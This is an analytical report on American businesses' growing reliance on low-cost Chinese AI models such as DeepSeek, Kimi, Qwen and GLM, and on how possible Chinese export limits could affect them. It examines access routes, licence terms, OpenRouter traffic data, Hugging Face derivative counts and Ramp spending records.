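# US companies' dependence on cheap Chinese AI models and China's possible limits on access

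## How American companies use Chinese models, and what could be taken away

Chinese companies make many of the cheapest capable AI language models, and during 2026 a growing number of American businesses began using them, mainly because of price, for work they had been buying from OpenAI and Anthropic. The leading Chinese developers also let anyone download many of their models, which the big American laboratories mostly do not do with their best ones. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials in Beijing were considering limits on foreign access, and in October the Chinese government published draft export rules. American companies that had just cut their AI bills now had to consider whether Chinese restrictions could raise them again.

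According to The Standard's *China tightens DeepSeek and other AI models*, a Hong Kong summary of a Wall Street Journal report, models from the start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had become highly popular in Silicon Valley and were now at the core of daily operations for companies of all sizes there. The Journal's Chinese edition called this reliance a new addiction, as relayed in TechNews' *中國醞釀對 DeepSeek 和月之暗面 AI 模型收緊管控* (2026). On 9 July, the news site Semafor wrote that limits on access could raise costs for many US businesses that had become dependent on cheap Chinese AI.

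Semafor's warning that costs would probably rise for many businesses comes from the Reuters story it was summarising, which The Straits Times in Singapore ran as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The claim therefore has only one source, and Semafor didn't estimate the size of the increase.

A model can also be popular without its users depending on it. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek-V4. That looks like dependence. For the Associated Press article *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, Chan and O'Brien (2026) interviewed Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, who had been using one Chinese model for calendar and email chores. Within days of a rival model's launch, he had switched to it for much of the day's work.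 Someone who can switch that quickly uses Chinese AI heavily but isn't tied to any one supplier. Whether a company is tied to a supplier depends a good deal on where its model runs and who controls the machine.

### Weights, tokens and the companies behind them

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 27 July, has 2.8 trillion of them in a file of 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and run it, within the terms of its licence. The file for a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays with the developer or a host the developer has authorised, and customers can only send the model questions.

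In either case, most companies never handle the model file themselves. Their software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers through an interface called an API, and they pay by the token, a short piece of text. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words (Fortune, 2026). Because anyone may run an open-weight model, hosting providers put the weights on their own servers and sell access, often in competition with the model's developer. Routers, of which OpenRouter is the best known, give customers a single interface and pass each request to one of many competing models and hosts.

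A company that has a model's weights can also change them through post-training, which means training the finished model further on the company's own data or tasks. It might use thousands of past customer complaints and the replies that settled them. The resulting model is tailored to that business, and reproducing it on a different base model takes work.

Five developers matter most here. DeepSeek, whose cheap model startled the American technology industry in early 2025, now offers the V4 family. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, has the large Qwen family and previewed Qwen3.8 Max in July 2026. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June, and MiniMax makes the series that includes M2.7. Experts who spoke to Chan and O'Brien considered the summer's models from Z.ai and Moonshot nearly as intelligent as the best American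 ones. According to The Standard's account, the Journal's industry sources were a little less positive, saying that Chinese models had not caught up but were winning customers by being "good enough" at a very low price.

### Four access routes

A company that says it has "moved to DeepSeek" may have done any of four things, and Beijing has much more power over the company in some of these cases than in others.

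| Access route | Who runs the servers | Who receives the data | What Beijing could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service (API, website or app) | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer | All use by American customers, at once |
| An American hosting provider | The host | The host | The supply of new weights |
| The company's own machines | The company, or a cloud firm that rents it servers | The company, and any such cloud firm | The supply of new weights |
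| A product built on a Chinese model | The product's maker, or its host | The product's maker and its host | New weights for the product's later versions |

The developer's own service is the easiest way to start using a Chinese model, but that access is also the easiest to lose. Every request goes to a company subject to Chinese law, and an order to refuse foreign accounts could take effect within hours. According to the Journal's report, the measures officials have considered include a power to restrict access for certain tiers of users, including foreign entities. The developer could also withdraw an old version or raise its price on its own. If a Chinese developer keeps a model closed, customers can use it only through the developer or a host the developer chooses.

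When a US company uses a Chinese model through an American host, such as Together AI or Fireworks AI, the Chinese developer sees neither the requests nor the answers, because the host runs its own copy of the weights on its own machines. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, members of Congress took an interest after Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, praised a Chinese model as fast and cheap, and Chesky then clarified that Chinese companies had no access to any data. That can be true of a company that uses a Chinese model constantly, but not of one that sends its customers' messages to the developer's own API.

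A router such as OpenRouter may offer the same model from its Chinese developer and from several American hosts. Unless the customer restricts the choice, the router picks the provider, often by price. A company can therefore send some requests to the Chinese developer, the route most exposed to a cut-off, and others to a much safer American host, without having chosen either. It can usually avoid the Chinese developer by changing its settings, which is one reason a cut-off of the developers' own services might do less damage than their traffic suggests.

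Running the model in-house gives the most control. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, models like DeepSeek's carry no licence fee and can run on hardware a company already has. That is broadly true of the smaller models, but the largest need more hardware than an ordinary company has. A common server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, so Kimi K3 does not fit on one, even before it processes any text. Firms without enough hardware will rent it or use a hosting provider.

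The last route, through American products built on Chinese models, is the hardest to see from outside. The Lowy Institute writes that Cursor, a popular American coding tool, has reportedly built versions of Kimi into its product. Cursor's Composer 2 model started from Kimi K2.5, which Cursor then trained further. A bank whose programmers use Cursor has a contract with an American company and may never have made a decision about Chinese AI. Beijing could not turn the product off, but if Moonshot stopped releasing new weights, Cursor would have to find another base for its next model and redo the post-training. Its customers would notice only if the new version were worse or more expensive.

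On three of the four routes, the US government rather than China's can cut off access, because it has the power to forbid American hosts to serve Chinese models.

### What the licences allow, and what may stop arriving

A company that has downloaded a model also needs a licence to run it lawfully. Many Chinese models are released under one of two permissive licences borrowed from open-source software. The MIT licence gives anyone free permission to use, copy, alter and sell the work, provided the copyright notice stays with it, and has no end date. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, the copyright grant is explicitly perpetual and irrevocable. DeepSeek releases its weights mostly under MIT, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), and Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0. The MIT text does not contain the word "irrevocable", and lawyers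 have occasionally argued about whether the omission matters. Even so, a developer that wanted to withdraw the licence would have to persuade a court to act against people who took the model on the terms it had published.

An export order would not help Beijing much either. It binds the exporter, so it can prevent a developer from uploading its next model, and perhaps make the developer take down the official copy of the last one, but by then hosts and users in many countries have their own copies. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) similarly observes of the controls under discussion in July that the public, scattered nature of open models complicates any attempt to restrict them. Beijing might pressure American companies that also do business in China, but everyone else would still have their copies.

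Some licences are more restrictive. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under an MIT licence with one added condition, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences. If a commercial product or service uses the model, or anything derived from it, and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its interface must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The condition doesn't affect most companies. Large companies don't have to pay, but they can't hide the model's origin, even if they post-train it, because the condition covers derived works. Kimi K2.5 carries a similar condition. Willison notes that Moonshot changed the licence again for K3, so a large company whose lawyers approved K2 needs them to review K3 separately.

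MiniMax restricted M2.7 further. The developer site BestHub reports that MiniMax calls the licence "MIT-style" but allows free use only for non-commercial purposes such as research and local experiments. Commercial use, which includes paid API access and deploying fine-tuned versions, needs MiniMax's written authorisation. An American company could have the model on its own disks and still need MiniMax's permission to use it commercially, which Beijing could instruct MiniMax to refuse. Whether a business could keep using an open-weight model therefore also depends on the licence.

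Licences of this sort do not guarantee future versions. K2's has the usual clause providing the software "as is", without warranty, and nobody owes the user a repair or an update. Weights do not wear out, so a company that lost access to future versions could keep running its systems as before. Over time, though, the model's knowledge would go stale and competitors would move on to better ones. Moonshot's major models usually come about six months apart, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Business Times. A Kimi user might therefore not miss anything for half a year. Moonshot expects the gap to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Washington's chip restrictions would be the cause of that delay, so a late Kimi release would not by itself be evidence of a Chinese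 cut-off.

DeepSeek could well offer a future model only through its paid API, without releasing the weights. On 3 December 2026 it published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model on its hosted service and for releasing the weights. The company says it remains committed to open weights, but TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy sets safety conditions on releasing the weights of its most capable models. In deciding whether to release them, DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model then available and with leading closed ones.

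Beijing's October draft would have a similar effect. According to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the proposed controls would cover transferring the technology or deploying it on servers abroad, but not using it through APIs, websites or apps. This would require licences for the safer routes while leaving the one on which American companies are most exposed unrestricted for now. If both measures work as described, a company that wants to use the newest Chinese model may have to send its data to the developer and accept that Beijing could later end the service.

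### Why the models are cheap and open

Much of the price advantage comes from a scarcity of advanced chips. American export controls keep the best US-designed chips out of China. These chips are around 20% faster than their Chinese competitors and use as much as 30% less power, according to the Bloomberg explainer *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*. Chinese engineers have responded by making models that need less computation per answer, mainly through a technique called mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the network into many smaller parts, called experts, and a routing component chooses a few of them to process each token. In DeepSeek's V4-Pro, about 3% of the model is active at any moment, so each token takes roughly a thirtieth of the arithmetic that the full network would require. All the weights must still be held in memory, so such a model can be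 cheap to run when it serves thousands of customers at once but awkward to run for a single customer.

Chinese models may be cheap partly because their developers build on research that American companies paid for. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that Chinese companies were doing this with recently released US models, and the Trump administration accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Beijing calls such charges groundless. According to Fortune, prices are also low because Chinese companies have thin margins and pay less for electricity than companies in many parts of the United States.

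These causes don't all apply equally when an American company hosts the model. An American host that runs V4-Pro benefits from its economical design and pays nothing towards its development, but it pays American electricity prices and has to make its own profit. Most of what makes the model cheap is in the model file, so American hosts with a copy would keep that advantage if China limited access.

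Giving away model weights makes business sense for Chinese developers because they have too few chips to serve users worldwide, and foreign companies are wary of sending them data. With open weights, someone else supplies the servers and keeps the data. The German broadcaster DW also attributes the turn to open, "good enough" models to the chip restrictions. The success of open models has drawn in other companies, including Baidu, which had kept its models closed but began releasing the weights of some flagship ones, according to a December 2025 brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

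Users won in this way bring in little money directly. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepSeek took in about $70.7 million in revenue in the first seven months of 2026, while seeking to raise some $7.4 billion from investors, who will presumably expect a return. Alibaba already sells Qwen 3.6-Plus only through its API, with no weights to download, although no export rule required this.

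## What traffic and download records show

Most claims about how many American companies use Chinese models are based on counts from OpenRouter, which publishes the number of tokens it handles each week for each model. The counts cover only OpenRouter's own customers. That makes them somewhat less representative than the Nielsen television ratings, to which Fortune (2026) compares OpenRouter's rankings, because Nielsen chooses its households to represent the country. Still, the counts measure actual use rather than survey answers.

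### The Chinese share of US companies' tokens

Using OpenRouter data, CNBC reported on 7 July 2026 that US companies had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%, according to a passage reprinted by Human Progress. The share had averaged 11% over the twelve months before that and 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). These two earlier periods overlap, so if both figures are simple averages of weekly shares, the share must have averaged around 16% between July 2025 and early February 2026, which means it was already rising before February.

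Higher numbers followed within two weeks. On 19 July The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, posted on X that the share had reached a record 58%, after briefly reaching 63% in the first week of July. Webull's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US Rivals* cites that post. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* gives the same numbers and adds that Chinese models first overtook American ones among US firms in March and that DeepSeek had become these firms' favourite.

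These numbers don't fully agree. A share of 58% can't be a record two weeks after a share of 63% unless the 58% is an average over several weeks, and neither account says whether it is. CNBC also gave the peak as 46% in the same week that the share was supposedly 63%. Its data may have ended in June, or the two counts may use different definitions.

*China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026), published in Fortune, puts Chinese models' share at 57% for one July week and credits OpenRouter. *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's figure was roughly 60%. All of these figures probably come from the same OpenRouter series within a few weeks of each other, so they don't confirm one another.

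| Period | Chinese share of US companies' tokens | Outlet that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | CNBC |
| Twelve months to early February 2026 | 11% on average | CNBC |
| Each week from 8 February 2026 to CNBC's report of 7 July | Above 30%, peak 46% | CNBC |
| First week of July 2026 | 63% | The Kobeissi Letter |
| Mid-July 2026 | 57% to 58% | Fortune, The Kobeissi Letter |
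| Late July 2026 | Roughly 60% | Bloomberg |

The July figures appear to be the latest for US companies alone. Since then the press has reported OpenRouter's worldwide totals, which are easy to misread.

### Worldwide traffic since July

OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week that ended on 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives figures for earlier weeks. For October, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports a count by the National Business Daily.

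| Week ended (2026) | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 |
| 11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 |
| 22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 |

The Chinese and American columns for November cover only the nine most-used models, six of them Chinese and three American. Nearly 80 trillion tokens, or 38% of the total, went to less-used models whose origin the reports don't give. Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of the traffic that week, and possibly much more. Dividing 111.2 by the sum of the two columns leaves out the less-used models and gives 85%, which is far too high to rely on. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) gave a share of the top ten models' traffic as if it were a share of the whole market.

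Weekly growth rates have the same problem. Chu reports that Chinese models' tokens rose by 51% in the week to 11 October, which works out at an increase of about 29 trillion. Yet traffic on the whole platform grew by only about 6 trillion. Most of the reported increase must have come from users switching models, or from models entering the top group with their existing traffic.

Over the 53 weeks to April 2026, Chinese laboratories' share of the top nine in OpenRouter's rankings rose from 15% to 52%, while the total grew elevenfold, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). Yicai Global reports that in late November 2025 the whole platform handled just 7.18 trillion tokens in a week, and MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine.

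A year later, the three leading American models handled 19 trillion tokens, more than twice the total for all models on OpenRouter a year earlier. American models therefore lost share on OpenRouter without losing traffic. Much of the Chinese growth came from work that was new to OpenRouter, and some of it may be work that customers would not have bought at American prices. A rising Chinese share doesn't necessarily mean that companies are abandoning American suppliers. Some did, but the totals would look much the same if most had kept their old models and added a cheap Chinese one.

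### How OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, one of its investors, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025, in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). They located each customer by the account's billing location, because location data from requests is often imprecise or anonymised. An American company's office in India may therefore count as Indian if it pays its own bill, and a group that runs its worldwide traffic through one American account counts as wholly American.

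Their method sorts customers by region but doesn't separate companies from individuals. The 2026 figures for "US companies" may use the same billing data with some further filter. eWeek, Wallstreetcn and 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, a detailed Chinese summary of the CNBC report, all use the term without defining it. The figures might well include individuals, such as freelance programmers in the US.

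The study classifies models by where their developers work, and it counts Taiwan and Hong Kong as Chinese. The Chinese total therefore probably leaves out some models built on Chinese weights. TNG, a German company known for merging versions of DeepSeek's models, is listed as a separate developer with 1.13 trillion tokens, more than Moonshot had in the same period. Under the study's rule those tokens would not count as Chinese, although TNG needs DeepSeek's weights to make its merged models.

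OpenRouter's token count covers both the text customers send and the text models produce. By late 2025 an average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, so input made up well over nine tenths of the count. Coding requests routinely had more than 20,000 tokens of input. Input adds up quickly with agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, because the model typically receives the accumulated material again at each step. An agent that takes 50 steps to fix a bug, with 20,000 tokens of code each time, adds a million tokens of input to the count but writes only 20,000, at 400 a step.

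Low prices encourage this kind of use. A programmer who watches every request to an expensive American model may let a DeepSeek agent run all night, which raises the Chinese share of tokens even if the agent gets no more done. Providers often charge less for repeated input, so spending grows more slowly than the token count. OpenRouter's ranking by spending differs considerably from its ranking by tokens. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of OpenRouter spending on programming in November, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%.

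Free offers distort the count further. Elon Musk's company xAI gave its coding model away for a while in 2025, so Aubakirova and colleagues left it out of their comparison of coding suppliers. When some consumer apps began offering xAI's models free that November, their use shifted within weeks from almost entirely programming towards general tasks. A Chinese developer that gave away a new model at launch would see its usage rise in the same way, and a weekly ranking by tokens does not separate paid use from free use.

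### Cheap models and routine work

The most heavily used Chinese models are mainly the small, fast ones. The top four in the November week all had "Flash" in their names, a label that several developers use for their cheaper line. DeepSeek's V4 Flash was OpenRouter's most-used model in mid-June, according to Digital Today. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* compares its price of $0.28 per million output tokens with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The limits that Reuters reported in July concerned China's most advanced models, but most of the tokens on OpenRouter go through less advanced ones. Companies that use Flash models for simple jobs could therefore lose access to the next flagship and hardly notice, unless the limits spread to the cheaper line.

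DeepSeek alone also accounts for much of the traffic. Its share of use on OpenRouter rose from around 9% in January to nearly 20% by mid-July, according to the public-radio story about Lindy carried by Michigan Public. In the November week, its two leading models handled 80.5 trillion tokens, or 38% of the platform's total. These figures are worldwide, but if US companies' use is similarly concentrated, a decision by DeepSeek alone to withhold new model weights would affect a large part of the Chinese AI they use.

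There is less data on how people use these models. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, businesses can use cheaper systems for routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service, and save premium models for harder problems. Older data from Aubakirova and colleagues show that in mid-2025, roleplay (interactive stories and characters) made up about a third of the tokens on Chinese open-weight models, and programming and technology together made up 39%. Roleplay and casual chat often exceeded two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40% to 60% of Qwen's.

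That breakdown comes from a sample of about 0.25% of requests, which software sorted using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Customers had to agree to the analysis and got a discount in return. A bank that guards its data would have refused, so the sample probably overrepresents hobbyists. It also covers users worldwide, and by late 2025 programming had grown to more than half of all tokens on the platform. Roleplay very likely makes up a smaller share of American companies' use in 2026 than of the sample, though how much smaller is unknown.

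A second traffic record supports the idea that companies adopt good new Chinese models quickly. Vercel, an American firm that hosts websites and runs a gateway to AI models, told CNBC that GLM-5.2 had the fastest adoption of any model it had tracked in 2026. In the model's first full week, daily tokens grew about 27-fold and the number of customers about 80-fold, 许 writes. Because few customers try a model in its first days, these growth rates are better evidence of how quickly use spread than of how large it became. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's traffic also rose through May and June.

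The same speed suggests many users could also leave quickly. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion tokens in the week to 11 October. Two weeks later its replacement, V4.1-Flash-1017, was at 33.6 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). By late November the older version was down to 15.4 trillion. Moving to a new version from the same developer is easy, but Aubakirova and colleagues also saw users switch between Chinese and non-Chinese models. In mid-2025, Chinese models handled most of the coding on open-weight models. By the last quarter, non-Chinese open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS series, had overtaken them, before slipping back somewhat.

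The study also followed groups of customers who started using a model in the same month. The most loyal groups, early users of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept about 40% of their members into the fifth month. DeepSeek struggled to keep a lasting group of users, though some left, presumably tried other models, and came back. This limited evidence looks more like customers shopping around than being unable to switch. However, it dates from 2025, before most American companies began using Chinese models, and businesses with post-trained models or carefully tuned prompts are surely slower to switch.

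### Use that never reaches a router

OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models on companies' own machines, and consumer apps, as Yicai Global points out. A company that buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or from Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, does not appear, however much it buys. The data do include some cloud use by customers who come through OpenRouter, because it passes certain requests on to cloud services. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that about 252 billion tokens went to Amazon's Bedrock this way on 26 August.

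OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Sinolytics describes them as mostly cost-conscious independent developers and start-ups rather than large enterprises. A router is most useful to customers who want to compare many models and switch often, and those customers are also likely to try a cheap Chinese model. A large company that uses a single American model has little reason to pay a middleman. If an insurer bought all its regular AI from Anthropic under a direct contract and used OpenRouter only to test DeepSeek, OpenRouter's figures would show it using only Chinese models.

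For these reasons, Chinese models probably have a much larger share of use on OpenRouter than in American business as a whole. LaunchLemonade, a platform for building agents in regulated industries, may be an example. According to 许, Claude and ChatGPT still led in use there, and GLM-5.2 had only reached the top five.

The record also leaves out some use of Chinese models. It excludes companies that run Qwen on their own machines or buy DeepSeek directly from an American host, just as it excludes those that buy directly from OpenAI. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so their decline on OpenRouter may not mean people are using them less. Large companies with strict data rules have the most reason to run models themselves. Self-hosted use would have to be enormous to offset the missing American contracts, but the gap between the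 two may be smaller than it first seems.

Router customers may also become more typical. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes routing as becoming a standard feature of coding tools, data platforms and expense software, and reports that the volume of Chinese models grew sevenfold between March and August. If bigger companies start using routers this way, part of the change in the US-company share will come from the new mix of customers, and OpenRouter's shares could rise or fall even if no company changes the models it uses.

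The published shares also don't show which provider handled each request, though OpenRouter has that information. A request to DeepSeek-V4 counts as Chinese even if an American host answers it, beyond Beijing's control. Until someone publishes a breakdown by provider for US companies, 58% is an upper limit on how much of their OpenRouter traffic an order to Chinese developers could interrupt, and the true figure may be far lower.

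### Downloads and derivative models

Downloads from Hugging Face, the American website where most developers of open-weight models publish their files, reflect some of the use that routers miss. Stanford HAI's December 2025 brief put Chinese developers at about 17% of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers at about 16%. The remaining two thirds belonged to neither country's developers. The Chinese lead surprised people because Meta's Llama models had dominated the field.

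Hugging Face records also show which models people build on. Someone who post-trains a model and uploads the result normally names the model it started from, and researchers can count these labels. The Stanford brief reports that about 63% of new derivatives in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. The later ATOM report finds that the share of new fine-tuned and adapted open models based on Alibaba's Qwen family alone rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Two partners at the investment firm Sequoia Capital used the ATOM count in an essay on America's position in open models, which Huxiu's *从1%到69%，美国AI对中国开源模型的依赖有多深？* (2026) summarises.

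Huxiu's introduction calls the 69% a share of American derivatives, but the figure it quotes is for all new derivatives, including those made by students and hobbyists outside the US. Each upload counts equally, whether it is an abandoned experiment or a product with a million users. Companies have little reason to publish a model they have post-trained on customers' complaints, and most of the derivatives that would be expensive to rebuild after a cut-off are probably not on the site.

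Downloads are an even weaker guide to use. Hugging Face counts requests for particular files, usually a small configuration file, and many of those requests are automated. A company that starts a new server every hour and fetches the model each time can produce hundreds of downloads a month from one application, while a hosting provider can download a model once and serve it to thousands of businesses. Small models get more downloads than very large ones like Kimi K3 because they are quick to fetch and popular for testing. The public totals also don't separate American companies from everyone else.

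The derivative counts are useful mainly because they cover people who post-train small models, while OpenRouter's data cover people who send agents through a router. Qwen leads clearly among derivatives but had no model among OpenRouter's four busiest in the November week. Yet in both groups the Chinese share rose from marginal to a majority within about two years. Neither a quirk in how OpenRouter defines a US company nor a few generous free offers could explain both increases.

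Neither source measures all the AI that American companies use, so neither shows how much of American business has switched to Chinese models. If OpenRouter carried a tenth of these companies' tokens and all the rest went to American models, a 58% Chinese share on OpenRouter would amount to less than 6% of all their tokens. If a fifth of the rest instead went to Chinese models running on companies' own machines and American hosts, the overall Chinese share would be about 24%.

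## What spending records and surveys show

Unlike token counts, card and invoice records show which AI suppliers American companies pay. The most detailed public source is Ramp, a New York company that issues corporate cards and handles bill payments. Ramp publishes a monthly index of the share of its customers that paid each leading AI vendor. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes a sample of more than 70,000 US businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the index covered more than 85,000 by the end of October 2026. A business counts as a user if it paid any amount for an AI product during the month.

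### DeepSeek in Ramp's records

DeepSeek came first on Ramp's June 2026 list of trending software vendors. Shen (2026) reported the ranking in the South China Morning Post article *More US firms turn to China’s DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI*, and other outlets repeated it. The list tracks businesses' first purchases from a vendor, so a company with few customers overall can lead it after one month of strong sales to new customers.

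In April, 0.1% of businesses on Ramp paid DeepSeek, compared with 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI, according to *US Firms Try DeepSeek as Silicon Valley AI Costs Rise* (Jungco, 2026). DeepSeek's share had briefly reached 0.3% in January 2025. The Decoder gives the sample at the time as over 50,000 companies, which would make 0.1% about 50 businesses.

Those businesses, though few, matter because they use the access route that Beijing could close fastest. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, noted that they appeared to be paying DeepSeek directly and therefore sending American data to servers in China.

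| Month (2026) | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Paid DeepSeek | Used a model-serving platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | – | – | 4.5% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 0.1% | – |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | – | 5.8% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | – | 6.1% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | – | 6.4% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | – | – |

The first three columns are shares of all businesses on Ramp, and the last is a share of those that spend money on AI. Most of the jump between April and June is due to Ramp changing its method to capture more of what companies pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp described OpenAI's share as essentially flat.

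October is the newest month of data, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives no figure for any Chinese vendor. DeepSeek's direct share may well have grown since April. It appeared twice on October's trending list (Kharazian, 2026, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*). The list's leader, TypeSafe AI, had won one percentage point of the market within a month of releasing a model called Jev. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gained 2.2 points in October. American businesses can evidently take up a new AI supplier quickly, but through April very few had begun paying DeepSeek directly.

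Ramp's customers are probably more likely to use AI than American businesses in general. In April 2025, Ramp estimated that 35.5% of businesses used AI, four times the Census Bureau's estimate, according to TBPN Digest (2025). A broader sample would therefore probably have put the already low figure for DeepSeek even lower.

### Chinese models behind American invoices

A card payment record shows which company was paid, but normally not which model was used. If a software firm pays Fireworks AI $5,000 for a month of DeepSeek V4, Ramp's record shows a payment to Fireworks AI, an American company. The record would look the same if the firm switched to an American open-weight model on Fireworks the next day.

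Payments to large cloud and data companies are even harder to trace to a particular model, because a single bill can cover storage, databases and AI. Databricks, an American data company, hosts GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models alongside Claude and GPT. Its public index names three developers in the open-weight category, all Chinese (Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot), and groups the rest under "other". Customers pay Databricks whichever model they use. Similarly, a company that pays for Cursor appears in Ramp's records as a Cursor customer, even if the model it uses was built on Kimi.

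DeepSeek's direct share fell quickly after January 2025. TBPN Digest attributes the drop partly to companies that, for security reasons, ran the model through the big cloud providers or on local servers. These companies still used the model but had either stopped paying DeepSeek or never paid it.

Some of this hidden money may soon go to China. In August, Fortune relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds. Under such a deal, an American company would pay Microsoft, and Microsoft would pass part of the money to Moonshot, but Ramp's data would still show only the payment to Microsoft.

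To get around the problem, Ramp counts customers of model-serving platforms, which sell access to hundreds of models, including Chinese ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* calls this its best, though imperfect, proxy for the use of open-source and Chinese models. In August, 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI used these platforms, or 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* says true use of open models is likely lower, because the platforms also sell access to closed models.

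The proxy also misses companies that use Qwen on their own machines, DeepSeek through a big cloud provider, or a product built on Kimi. Kulp's interviews for IT Brew, in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026), suggest these groups aren't negligible. Kulp reports that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries, where companies often want to keep data on their own systems. Such companies might pay for chips and engineers but never pay a model vendor. The 6.4% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of AI-spending businesses that use Chinese models.

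Ramp's figures are more useful for describing the businesses that use these platforms. In June, the median business using them spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-spending business. That figure had risen 21% in a month, so cheap models weren't visibly reducing total AI spending at the median. Of the businesses using these platforms, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, 85.8% paid OpenAI, and 96.4% paid at least one of the two. Only about two in a thousand AI-spending businesses used a platform and paid neither company.

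A company with an Anthropic or OpenAI account has already approved the supplier and connected at least some of its work, which would make a Chinese cut-off easier to handle. But a company counts among the 96.4% however little of its work goes through that account. A start-up could run its whole product on DeepSeek and still be counted because it pays for ten Claude subscriptions for its programmers.

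Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* finds that first-time buyers still choose the American laboratories, while more advanced spenders are turning to open models. Those advanced spenders matter a great deal commercially because, Kharazian writes, 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. A count that weights every company equally would hardly change if a few dozen of the largest spenders switched to Chinese models.

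### Surveys of buyers

Surveys could fill the gaps in payment records, because buyers can report which models they use and where those models run, but few surveys include those questions. McKinsey's 2026 survey, which Benaich summarises, had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries in May and June, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. That result doesn't distinguish Chinese models from American ones. Benaich's firm, Air Street Capital, invests in AI companies.

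In December 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published a survey of about 500 decision-makers at US companies. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 40% of corporate spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, which left at most 12% for all other developers, including Chinese ones. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, although Ramp's payment records also put Anthropic first. A bigger weakness for measuring the use of Chinese models is that the survey predates 2026, when their share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter rose most steeply.

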